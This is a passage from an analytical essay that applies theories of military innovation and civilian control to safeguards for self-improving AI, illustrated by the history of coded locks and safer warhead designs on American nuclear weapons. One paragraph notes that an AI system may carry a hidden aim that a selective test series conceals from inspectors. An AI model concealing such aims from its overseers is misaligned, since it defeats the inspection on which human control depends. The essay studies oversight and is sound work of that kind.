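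Applied to a single service, the theory predicts that a cheap device that fits existing routines will spread quickly, and that a safeguard that needs new staff, training and a chain of approval will spread slowly even if the equipment costs almost nothing. For self-improving AI, a filter that blocks certain commands is closer to the cheap device, while an independent team with authority to stop a training run requires much more organizational change.

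Grissom's cultural school adds imitation as a cause of innovation. Griffin reports that Theo Farrell and Terry Terriff found that services change when senior leaders reshape their culture, when a shock forces them to, or when they copy other professional militaries. A safeguard might therefore spread because a respected foreign military already uses it, even if nobody has calculated its benefits.

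### Why organizations learn slowly from near-accidents

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) tries to explain why the organizations that handle American nuclear weapons had so many close calls. He argues there, and again in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, that large organizations rely on routines because they have a limited ability to calculate and coordinate. Their units also have conflicting goals. Some leaders put safety first, while others want more output, a larger unit or a promotion. Sagan combines this with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody planned and whose processes leave little slack.

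Optimists reply that organizations can become highly reliable by adding backups, learning from their mistakes and building a strong safety culture. Sagan thinks each of these can backfire. For example, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling over a warning radar in Greenland so that headquarters could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. Nobody at headquarters had imagined that the bomber might crash and set off one of its weapons, which would have seemed to confirm an attack.

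Blame makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Leaders have an incentive to blame the operator, since firing one person is usually easier than changing a procedure. Operators respond by not reporting incidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so they could launch them independently. After the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

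Underreporting can change even a careful officer's decision. The two-year officer in the earlier example buys the fix at the true hazard of 10% a year. Now suppose subordinates report only a quarter of near-accidents, and the officer estimates the hazard from those reports. The estimate is 2.5% a year, which puts the expected loss at about 5 units. That is half of what the fix costs, so the officer declines it.

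Sagan's theory therefore predicts bursts of safety work after accidents too public to hide. It also predicts that organizations will prefer visible additions, such as extra checks, to redesign. They often add backups because they have to be seen doing something, or because the backups bring some unit more staff and money. A reporting channel that bypasses the people who might take the blame should speed up real fixes.

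The theory explains close calls better than it explains why none of them became an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan acknowledges this, writing that the commands performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). But Sagan is not the optimists' only critic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that research on highly reliable organizations has limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

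### Orders, monitoring and punishment

Feaver's theory covers what happens after civilians give an order. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) adapts an economic model of employers and employees, with civilians as the principals and the military as their agent. According to *Agency Theory*, an article on the book, the military "works" when it does what civilians want and "shirks" when it pursues something else, even if it does so energetically. Its choice depends on whether it expects civilians to notice and punish shirking.

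A simplified version shows why the expectation of punishment matters. Let *c* be what an order costs the service, *d* the chance that civilians detect evasion, *q* the chance that they punish what they detect, and *F* the penalty. The service complies when

*d* · *q* · *F* > *c*.

Suppose a safeguard leaves the service 10 units worse off, the penalty for evading it is 50 units, and civilians detect half of all evasion. If punishment were automatic, as in earlier versions of the model, the expected penalty would be 25 and the service would comply. Feaver drops that assumption. If civilians punish only 30% of the evasion they detect, the expected penalty is 7.5 and the service evades the order. Inspection alone would restore compliance only if civilians detected more than two thirds of evasion.

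Some safeguards are much easier to inspect than others. An inspector can see whether a warhead has a lock. But a service can run hundreds of tests on an AI system and omit the one that would have revealed a hidden aim, and an inspector may not know the test was missing. Monitoring also takes money and attention, and the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* notes that civilians monitor less intrusively as these demands grow. Secrecy increases them further. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the secrecy that deceives enemies is also a "handy rationale for fending off meddlers at home", and the Strategic Air Command went to great lengths to keep its nuclear war plan from politicians and Pentagon officials.

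In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect commanders who lose autonomy because of better monitoring to bargain harder over the resources that a president commits to a crisis. A military service that accepts close supervision of its AI might similarly ask for more computing power or a larger role in return.

In Feaver's model, the military also cares about honor, about not risking its people's lives needlessly, about overwhelming superiority in battle, and about autonomy. Honor reduces shirking even where inspection is weak. A device that keeps a bomb from exploding near its crew protects the military's own people, so it should meet less resistance than one that lets an outsider disable the bomb. Civilians may also find it hard to judge a service's objection that a safeguard would reduce readiness, because they depend on the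 service to tell them by how much. *Agency Theory* compares this to relying on a mechanic who profits from expensive repairs.

The theories lead to these predictions:

| Theory | Who pushes | Who resists | How long it takes | What speeds it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian pressure | Civilian leaders, with a maverick officer | Most of the service | Until civilians take an interest | A threat to move the work elsewhere |
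| Promotion paths | Respected senior officers | Established branches | Two to three decades if it needs a new career path | Promotions for safety work |
| Service rivalry | A service that gains money or missions | A service that loses them | Less time under competition than cooperation | Civilians who reward the safer service |
| Adoption capacity | Anyone with a cheap, simple fix | Units whose routines it disrupts | Short for add-ons, long for new staffs and procedures | Lower cost and less disruption |
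| Organization theory | Safety-minded leaders, after an accident | Units that value output more | Bursts of partial fixes | Reports that bypass the people at fault |
| Agency theory | Civilian principals | A service that would lose autonomy | As long as evasion goes undetected or unpunished | Easy inspection and credible punishment |

### What AI adoption in 2026 adds

In the first two theories, somebody outside or at the top of a service overcomes its caution, but that person may not want safety. At the Pentagon, civilians are pushing hard for speed. The January 2026 AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The strategy also called for adopting the most advanced models within 30 days of their release.

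Under agency theory, a cautious officer who tests a model and quietly delays it past the deadline is shirking, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, because civilians "have the right to be wrong". The officer may warn them, even strenuously, but then has to carry out the order. Good civilian control therefore produces safety only if civilians ask for safety and understand the warnings they receive.

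Horowitz's distinction between money and organizational change fits the other evidence well. On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of companies whose advanced models it allows on its most highly classified networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in its evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity. Contracts are fairly easy to sign once there is funding, but building an organization that can evaluate eight companies' changing models takes much longer. The department also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so pressure from its leaders had not been enough even to get AI adopted on schedule.

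Some demand for testing may come from users. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model when nobody knows how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. A commander who wants people to use AI therefore has a reason to test it first. But this incentive is strongest for errors that operators can see, and misalignment may not produce visible errors.

### Do the theories fit safeguards?

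Rosen defines innovation as changing how a main combat branch fights or creating a new branch. Most safety features do neither and are closer to what Nielsen calls reform, a significant new or improved program or policy that corrects a known deficiency. They should be easier to adopt because a reform doesn't need a new theory of victory, and they may take less time than the two or three decades that innovation took in Rosen's cases. The strategist Bernard Brodie, cited in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, thought that improved weapons shouldn't cause great resistance in themselves. Services have more trouble with what the weapons imply for doctrine, tactics and organization.

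But a reform depends on someone identifying the deficiency, and rare accidents provide little feedback. A service can discover poor marksmanship at its next exercise. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, however, a service that does nothing for ten years has about an 82% chance of seeing no accident, and may reasonably but wrongly conclude that its existing precautions are adequate.

A safety feature also lacks the support that a new way of fighting eventually gains. Naval aviators wanted more aircraft carriers and became admirals who could buy them. A circuit that prevents accidental detonation doesn't create a group of officers who owe their careers to it, so Rosen's mechanism may never start. The initiative may have to come from people whom neither Rosen nor Posen emphasizes. In *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, Sagan credits engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons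 laboratory, with getting safer designs into warheads, often against opposition from senior Air Force civilians as well as officers. That opposition fits poorly with any theory that sets civilians against the military.

Grissom noticed that all four schools focused on change from the top, and called for more work on change from below. Later research is only partly encouraging. Griffin reports evidence from Afghanistan that excellent improvisation by soldiers can reduce the pressure on the institution to learn. Similarly, if operators find a way around a fault in an AI tool, the people who could fix it might never learn of it.

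Nielsen's own case, the US Army after Vietnam, is more hopeful. Its senior officers reformed training, equipment, organization and doctrine together over roughly two decades, without creating a new branch. They could do this largely because one command had authority over all four. An AI safety office with similarly broad authority could make up for some of the missing career incentives. But the Army's reformers were also preparing for a war they expected to fight, which gave everyone a reason to cooperate.

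Horowitz's theory is somewhat weaker when applied to safeguards. States adopt a rival's innovation partly because they fear defeat without it, and safeguards on a rival's arsenal don't add to that fear. Feaver's and Sagan's theories are less affected, because they rely on autonomy, blame and conflicting goals, which matter whether or not a device helps win battles.

The theories' predictions differ most clearly for a safeguard that is cheap but takes control away from commanders. Horowitz's emphasis on cost suggests that it should spread quickly unless it disrupts the organization, while Posen's and Feaver's accounts suggest that it would meet resistance. An expensive safeguard that leaves command arrangements alone should spread slowly by Horowitz's account and meet little resistance by the other two. The history of American nuclear weapons allows a rough comparison, because coded locks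 restricted what local commanders could do with a weapon, while safer warhead designs mainly required money and engineering effort.

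## How did locks get onto nuclear weapons?

The coded locks on American nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links (PALs), spread slowly. Engineers had a suitable switch by 1960. President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, but some of those weapons had none until about 1976. Until 1977, crews of the Minuteman missiles in the United States could launch them without a code from outside, and submarine missiles went without coded locks for even longer.

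### American weapons in allied hands

After the Second World War, Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). By 1959 the armed services had gained custody of the weapons at their own storage sites, and the United States was sending more of them to Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war. The law barred foreign governments from possessing American atomic weapons, and in 1958 the Pentagon had assured Congress that warheads would stay separate from allied aircraft and missiles. But in January 1960 NATO's supreme commander decided to keep allied strike forces on alert with complete nuclear weapons aboard, and the practice began that July.

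American control now depended on small detachments of custodians. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), reports that some missiles needed two keys to launch. An American held one and an allied officer held the other, so US custody "hung by the thin thread" of a single key.

A subcommittee of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured the bases in late 1960. Harold Agnew, who ran the weapons division at the Los Alamos laboratory, went along as scientific adviser. The details are hazy, but the usual story is that someone asked a young American sentry in Germany what he would do if the pilot of an allied aircraft carrying a nuclear bomb tried to take off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot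 the bomb instead.

The subcommittee's report reached Kennedy soon after he took office in January 1961. It accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act and recommended a PAL on every weapon in NATO Europe. Kennedy had strong leverage to act on it because the services needed his approval to send weapons abroad. That May he allowed further shipments for American forces but stopped new ones for allied forces. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, held those up until plans for PALs were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

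### From a safety switch to a lock

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the lock to Sandia engineers' work on a different problem. They were fitting warheads with sensors that kept a weapon from arming until they detected the motion of a real flight. Soldiers put demolition charges in place by hand, so those weapons never undergo such distinctive motion. Sandia engineer Don Wilkes had invented a switch that could replace the sensor. It sat inside the weapon and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside.

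Two of Wilkes's colleagues described the switch to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After touring Europe, Agnew saw that it could also solve the custody problem, because an ally could have the bomb on its aircraft while Americans kept the code. Livermore, a rival weapons laboratory, had begun similar research by about 1958, partly in connection with RAND's work on unauthorized detonations.

No armed service had asked for the device. Stevens thinks this was typical of Sandia, which liked to show that hardware worked long before any user said they needed it. So when Congress started to worry about custody, the engineers already had a device to offer.

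### How a PAL works

A permissive action link (PAL) blocks a circuit or compartment that a crew must use to arm the weapon. With the early electromechanical version, two custodians ran a cable from a decoder to the warhead and turned knobs to enter a four-digit number. Each knew only two of the digits. If the number was right, gears and cams inside the weapon turned until a switch closed, which took between 30 seconds and two and a half minutes.

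A four-digit code has 10,000 possible combinations. A thief who could try one every 30 seconds would need about 83 hours to try them all, and on average would find the right one in half that time. Longer codes help, but limiting the number of tries helps more. If a weapon had a six-digit code and disabled itself after ten wrong entries, someone guessing at random would have one chance in 100,000 of unlocking it.

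Designers added these features over several generations:

| Type | Code | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Mechanically blocks a part needed for arming |
| Category A | Four digits | Switch inside a missile warhead, opened with a portable decoder |
| Category B | Four digits | Control from a cockpit; crews can relock the weapon or change its code; later versions limit tries |
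| Category C | Six digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Six digits | Accepts several codes, for unlocking different groups of weapons, training or disabling |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Apparently similar to Category D |

A thief can also ignore the code and wire around the lock. According to Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, designers saw this as the harder problem from the start. In 1961 Livermore began work on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 it had shown that the approach worked. Locks in Categories D and F use this approach.

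The early switches had weaknesses. Wilkes's design was noisy, and its sounds might have given away the code. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, spent about two weeks trying to pick a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, then found a way to pick it. Stevens concludes that for this kind of test, knowing the technology well may matter more than being independent of its designers.

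### Why the services objected

The armed services strongly opposed locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness", and thought the weapons in Europe were already safe enough. They were defending the "always" half of the always/never demand.

General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, warned about the risks of putting locks on nuclear weapons at a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in September 1962 (1962). He expected communications in a nuclear war to be "tenuous". If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might be unable to use their own weapons. He warned that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device that engineers had rushed.

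Some evidence supported this fear. Holifield's group had visited a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. A code sent over those lines might well have arrived late or not at all. Both men wanted better communications, which would have answered the objection but would take time to build.

Three high-level committees, each led by the military or by Pentagon officials, studied whether to put locks on nuclear weapons in 1961 and early 1962. Some recommended no locks because they thought guards and procedures were enough. *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, an October 1961 memo to Kennedy, reported that a task force under General Earle Partridge considered existing safeguards against accidental detonation and unfriendly seizure adequate.

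The services did win a change of name during these studies, from the engineers' "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which emphasized allowing use. Stevens calls the difference "subtle but critical". Holifield was still using the old name in the summer of 1962.

### Kennedy's order

In April 1962 Kennedy tied the locks to more weapons for allied forces, which the Pentagon wanted. His order, NSAM-143, approved the weapons and told the AEC to develop PALs as soon as practicable. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memo of May 29, included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

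Wiesner thought a lock could have four purposes, each harder to achieve than the one before:

- stopping a deranged individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- making a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it by force.

He believed the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. To be useless to its captors, a weapon would need a way to destroy itself when someone tampered with the lock, and nobody had developed such a mechanism yet.

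He also gave costs and completion dates for five programs. The smallest, covering the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Locking every weapon assigned to allied forces would cost $10.2 million and take until December 1963. For $23.4 million, the AEC could also lock the weapons of American forces committed to NATO, including those in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, by August 1964. Kennedy chose the $23.4 million program on June 6 in NSAM-160.

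More than half of the money was therefore for weapons in American hands, which had not worried Congress's committee. Holifield wanted protection against saboteurs, spies and what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in an allied army. He told Lemnitzer that the order "went a little bit further than we had anticipated", and that locks on American ships might needlessly delay the weapons' use. Administration officials wanted the same rules for American and allied units. The civilians who had forced the issue agreed on locks for allies but not for Americans, which gave the services a chance to resist locks on their own weapons.

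Wiesner had also tried to answer the objection that locks would reduce readiness. He pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, the American custodian in the field could have it, which would restore the previous readiness and control. This made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a command could install every required lock and still leave the same people able to fire the weapons.

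### Fourteen years to cover Europe

The program started quickly. Stevens dates the first kits, for missile warheads in Air Force custody, to 1961, about seven months after the AEC authorized the funding. They cannot have been in wide use, since Wiesner still described the hardware as "development quality" in May 1962. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, the Jupiters in Turkey had no PALs, and the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. The following March, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO locks the government's highest priority.

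Sandia sent engineers to Europe to help the troops work out procedures and deal with faulty batteries. Some officers resented the locks because they believed civilians had forced them to use hardware that made missions less likely to succeed. In Stevens's experience, some of these officers never stopped resenting the locks.

The plan was also changing. In July 1964, a month before Wiesner's completion date, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about a modified installation of PALs on various weapons, according to the President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, an online archive. Ten years later, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. It took two more years to install the remaining PALs.

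The job thus took about 14 years, although Wiesner had expected it to take 26 months from the date of the order. Weapons that arrived after 1964 may account for some of the delay, but NSAM-160 covered future deployments too. Judged against the president's order, the Pentagon underinvested in these locks. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since the whole program was priced at $23.4 million and had top priority.

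Better locks spread slowly too. Wiesner had recommended mechanical combination locks for some bombs only as an interim measure, but Stein and Feaver found that about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks in 1981. Sandia had finished developing more advanced, tamper-resistant systems by 1965, then shelved them "to await a customer" and disbanded the team. In a government list that President and the Bomb dates to 1975, several newer weapons have Category D locks, but the Army's demolition charges, which Wilkes's switch could have protected and flight sensors could not, have only combination locks.

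### The Strategic Air Command and the row of zeros

The Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept most of its weapons in the United States, with American crews, so worries about allied custody did not apply to them. But officials knew that Americans might also use the weapons without authorization. In the State Department's 1961 *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, a participant named Stern explained that concern about command and control within the United States had led to the permissive link, and that NATO could use the same principles. A general who served under Thomas Power, SAC's commander at the time, later said he used to worry that Power "was not stable".

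SAC's missiles nevertheless got locks much later than the weapons in Europe. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), written in August, put off a decision until officials had a feasibility report. Ten months earlier, officers at Malmstrom had rigged their Minuteman missiles for independent launch.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally made sure that the Minuteman force got its locks. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) wrote that Strategic Air Command had installed the locks but quietly set them all to zeros so that they could not impede a launch. As a launch officer in the early 1970s, Blair had used a checklist that required crews to confirm that every digit on the locking panel was zero. He recounts that McNamara was "absolutely shocked and outraged" when he told him.

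The Air Force disputes this. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told the House Armed Services Committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. Under a 1973 technical manual, the eight code switches normally stayed at 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering a code, so a crew member turned another switch to "enable". By March 1978 the checklist had a step for dialing in an unlock code that came with the launch order. According to its official history for 1977, SAC needed to remove the launch enable code from the launch control center.

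This dispute may be partly about words. If the equipment stored the real code and released it when someone turned the switch, the zeros were only a setting, and the Air Force's denial could be literally true. But McNamara would still have been wrong about what the locks did. Before 1977 every crew had what it needed to enable its missiles, so the locks gave little protection against the crews themselves.

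The two accounts also suggest different reasons why SAC changed the system. In 2004 Blair stressed his own warnings that terrorists might seize a launch center. According to the SAC history he quoted in 2015, SAC wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty. That meant relaxing the rule that two people must always watch each other, and a code from outside would make up for it. Blair adds that SAC ultimately wanted to save money by having fewer crews. SAC's bombers got coded controls at about the same time.

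### The Navy's exemption and the British comparison

NSAM-160 covered the bombs on American carriers in European waters, but the Navy kept its weapons at sea largely free of PALs. Stein and Feaver describe a practice of activating the locks only when weapons such as nuclear depth charges came ashore. The Navy argued, reasonably, that foreigners had no custody of its weapons and little chance of capturing them, and that a submerged submarine might not receive a code. Its ballistic missile submarines relied instead on several keys held by different people and on procedures that involved most of the crew.

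The exemption lasted for decades. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists coded systems for bombers, for cruise missiles on submarines and for land-based missiles, but none for ballistic missiles on submarines. The Navy added a coded control to these missiles more than thirty years after Kennedy's order. Officers were always less able to act alone on a submarine than in a launch center or a cockpit, so these missiles may have been the least dangerous ones to leave without locks.

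In 1949, American and British air force commanders arranged to store complete American atomic weapons in Britain, and Kennedy's program later covered the American weapons there. Britain did not put coded locks on its own bombs. Crews armed them with a simple key until the Royal Air Force retired the last of them in 1998, and British Trident submarines can still fire without a code from London. British governments had no foreign custodians to worry about, and they trusted their officers much as the US Navy trusted its own. In both countries, fear of weapons in foreign hands did more to bring about locks than fear of the country's own officers.

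### Which theory fits the case

Posen's theory of civilian pressure explains how the locks began. The military services did not want them, but a congressional committee and a president overruled the services. Agnew, a civilian scientist, played the part that Posen gives to a maverick officer. Horowitz's theory attributes slow adoption to cost and to organizational disruption. Cost explains very little of the delay, but disruption can account for it, since codes required new procedures, reliable communications and people to manage them.

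Feaver's agency theory better explains what happened after the order. The services moved fastest on weapons that the White House and Congress were both watching, and more slowly where civilians disagreed or stopped checking. The Minuteman case also shows that a lock is harder to inspect than it looks. A visitor to a launch center could see the panel without knowing that the crew could launch regardless of the code. McNamara was mistaken because he lacked accurate information about what SAC had done with his locks. Short tenure cannot explain his mistake, since he ran the Pentagon for seven years.

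The record only partly fits the idea that competition with the Soviet Union led the United States to put safety aside. Kennedy ordered the locks when tension was highest, between the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962. The United States completed the program during the détente of the 1970s, which fits the idea better.

None of these theories explains why the switch existed before anyone wanted it. It existed because engineers were free to build things that no service had ordered. Civilian pressure also doesn't easily explain why SAC adopted real codes, since SAC seems to have acted largely for its own convenience. The long delay in Europe is even harder to explain. Allied custody was the strongest argument for locks, and by 1963 the program had money, a presidential order and the highest national priority. Yet until two allies were fighting each other, civilian leaders seem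 not to have noticed that many weapons still had no locks.

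## Why did safer warhead designs take two decades to reach the stockpile?

Safer warhead designs, unlike coded locks, did not interfere with the chain of command. By 1972, engineers at Sandia had worked out a fairly cheap way to keep a fire or crash from setting off a warhead electrically. Yet at the beginning of 1990, nearly half of American nuclear weapons still lacked this protection.

### What can go wrong in a warhead

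A warhead has a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by ordinary high explosive. When a crew fires the weapon, detonators set off the explosive at several points almost simultaneously, and the blast squeezes the pit hard enough to start a nuclear explosion. In a crash or a fire, the explosive might go off at a single point. Stray electricity might also fire all the detonators together, as in an intentional detonation.

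A warhead is one-point safe if an explosion that starts at any single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT. The United States has required this since 1968, and the nuclear design has to meet the standard without relying on any added safety device. But the standard doesn't cover the case where all the detonators fire at nearly the same moment. Kidder warned in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (1991) that this would cause a large nuclear explosion unless the warhead also had a mechanical device to prevent it.

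Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) is designed to keep stray electricity from firing a warhead's detonators. The parts that fire them sit behind a barrier, and power can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. The most authoritative public account is *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written for the House Armed Services Committee by the Drell panel, three physicists chaired by Sidney Drell. The panel reported that a single strong link should fail in less than one accident in a thousand, so two independent links should both fail in less than one in a million.

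That calculation holds only if the links fail independently. If a fire that defeated one link had a one-in-ten chance of defeating the other, the combined chance would be one in 10,000. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part such as a capacitor that the warhead cannot detonate without. It fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links do, so a fire hot enough to let stray current through should already have disabled the warhead.

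Insensitive high explosive is much less likely than conventional explosive to detonate in a crash. According to the Drell panel, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. Even without a nuclear explosion, a warhead whose explosive detonates can spread plutonium over roughly 100 square kilometers, compared with about one square kilometer if the warhead only burns. But insensitive explosive has only two thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

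A fire-resistant pit has a metal shell that should hold molten plutonium for several hours in burning jet fuel, at about 1,000°C. The shell may fail in burning missile propellant, which Kidder puts at about 2,000°C, and it does not help if the explosive detonates. Fire-resistant pits are therefore most useful in bombs and cruise missiles that already have insensitive explosive.

### Three crashes and the Walske letter

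In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Later analysis found that a single switch had stayed in its safe position and kept one of them from exploding at full force. The same kind of switch had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents.

In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off and scattered plutonium around a village. In January 1968 a B-52 on the Greenland patrol that Sagan describes crashed near Thule, and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs went off. None of the six bombs produced a nuclear yield.

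SAC stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert that year. The Drell panel found that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. Ending the flights was probably the most effective safety measure of the period, and it needed no new hardware. But loaded bombers still stood beside runways, ready to take off within minutes.

Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the AEC, set new numerical limits in a letter of March 14, 1968. They covered the chance that a malfunction in a warhead's own components would cause a nuclear explosion before launch:

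- one in a billion over the warhead's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million for each accident or other exposure to abnormal conditions.

Earlier requirements had typically limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without making clear whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. According to Stevens, who ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, this bothered Walske because, if the figure meant per weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have about a one-in-100 chance of such an explosion. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance falls to one in 100,000.

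Walske's limits did not cover scattered plutonium, although that was the harm in Spain and Greenland, and the government still had no numerical standard for it in 1990. The limits were also requirements for future weapons, so no one had to fix the existing ones to meet them. Walske told the AEC he understood that the new standards would not make weapons slower or more expensive to develop.

### How Sandia arrived at ENDS

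Sandia had been slow to take up nuclear safety. In 1967, Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California branch, campaigned to publish a report calling for reform of the laboratory's safety work. His manager, Bob Peurifoy, refused to approve it because he thought the evidence didn't support the conclusions. Peurifoy later became the most persistent advocate of safer warheads. In 1968, after a management review, Sandia created a separate nuclear safety department and put Stevens in charge.

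One early effort, Project CRESCENT, tried to design a bomb that could survive almost any accident. The engineers wanted a case strong enough to keep the explosive from detonating in a crash, but this made the bomb several inches wider and correspondingly heavier. Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it. The project was more successful with electrical safety. It produced a switch that responded only to a particular train of pulses, whereas older devices responded to a 28-volt current, which a damaged aircraft might easily supply.

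Stevens also wanted a design whose safety didn't depend on calculated odds. Contractors were producing extremely small probabilities for missile accidents without accident data to support them. To see how hard it would be to calculate such odds properly, his group analyzed the wiring of a hypothetical electric stove, which they considered a reasonable stand-in for an early nuclear weapon. Even Sandia's fastest computer couldn't examine all the possible failures.

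They therefore stopped trying to predict everything a damaged weapon might do and looked for a few parts whose behavior followed from well-understood physics. They arranged these parts so that safety didn't depend on how the rest of the weapon behaved. This led to the combination of strong links, weak link and barrier, which they had worked out by mid-1969 and described to the Pentagon in 1970.

Tests on burned components showed that heat charred the plastic in circuit boards and turned it from an insulator into a conductor, so current could flow between wires that a circuit diagram showed as separate. Sandia then urged the government to halt production of the warhead for the Walleye glide bomb and recall the five or so already delivered. Engineers added fuses, and production resumed. These few warheads had not yet reached the field, and fixing them was easy compared with fixing the thousands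 of weapons already there.

### The Fowler letter

Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. By the end of the year he had reviewed the stockpile and concluded that bombs and missiles carried by aircraft were a serious risk. He proposed installing ENDS in four older types of bomb, and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, agreed.

The first opposition came from inside Sandia, where senior managers heard the proposal in February 1974. Stevens reports that their reactions ranged from indifference to open opposition. Some said that it would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In April, Fowler and Peurifoy briefed Major General Ernest Graves, who ran the AEC's military work, but he offered no support.

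Fowler then put their concerns in a letter to Graves dated November 15, 1974. He recommended retiring or modifying seven types of weapon over the next decade and replacing four others with safer designs. Until then, he wrote, the secretary of defense should know about the danger, and the services should keep these weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons".

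Graves and Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, visited Sandia to see an exhibit of burned and crushed components. According to Stevens, both reacted angrily. But Cotter's assistant, Colonel Richard Brodie, soon had insensitive explosive made mandatory for the B77, the only new weapon then in development. Brodie later retired from the Air Force and joined Sandia, where he drew up a plan to improve the whole stockpile. By 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing on burned components.

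### Studies, and a few retrofits

The main official response to Fowler was another study. In May 1975 the Pentagon and the AEC's successor agency agreed to examine the safety of every weapon in the stockpile. Stevens suspected that such studies were often a way to delay action, but he thought highly of this one. Teams from the services and laboratories graded each weapon against the same standard and ranked accidents by severity and likelihood so that officials could decide what to fix first.

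Brodie used the results in 1977 to write a schedule of retirements, modifications and replacements that the weapons plants could carry out alongside their existing work. The Department of Energy, which had just taken over the weapons laboratories, sent a version of the schedule to the Pentagon in September 1978. The Pentagon endorsed the goal in principle the following March, but preferred to wait for new weapons. It would consider modifying old weapons only if this didn't interfere with producing the new ones.

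It accepted two of the proposed retrofits, asked for more study of ten other weapon systems and excluded 17. Stevens writes that the government modified the hardware of only three weapon types, though early retirements and changes in deployment met the plan's goals for six. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that engineers had identified the fixes in 1973 but nobody had begun modifying weapons until 1984. The Department of Energy office that coordinated the plan had at least three directors in a decade, so Sandia's engineers were often the only people who remembered what had been agreed.

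### The SRAM-A missile

The last big dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that SAC's bombers carried. Its warhead dated from 1972 and had neither ENDS nor insensitive explosive. The Drell panel was particularly concerned about a fire while crews were practicing engine starts, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway. Either could scatter plutonium and might cause a nuclear explosion. Critics had been warning of these dangers since 1974.

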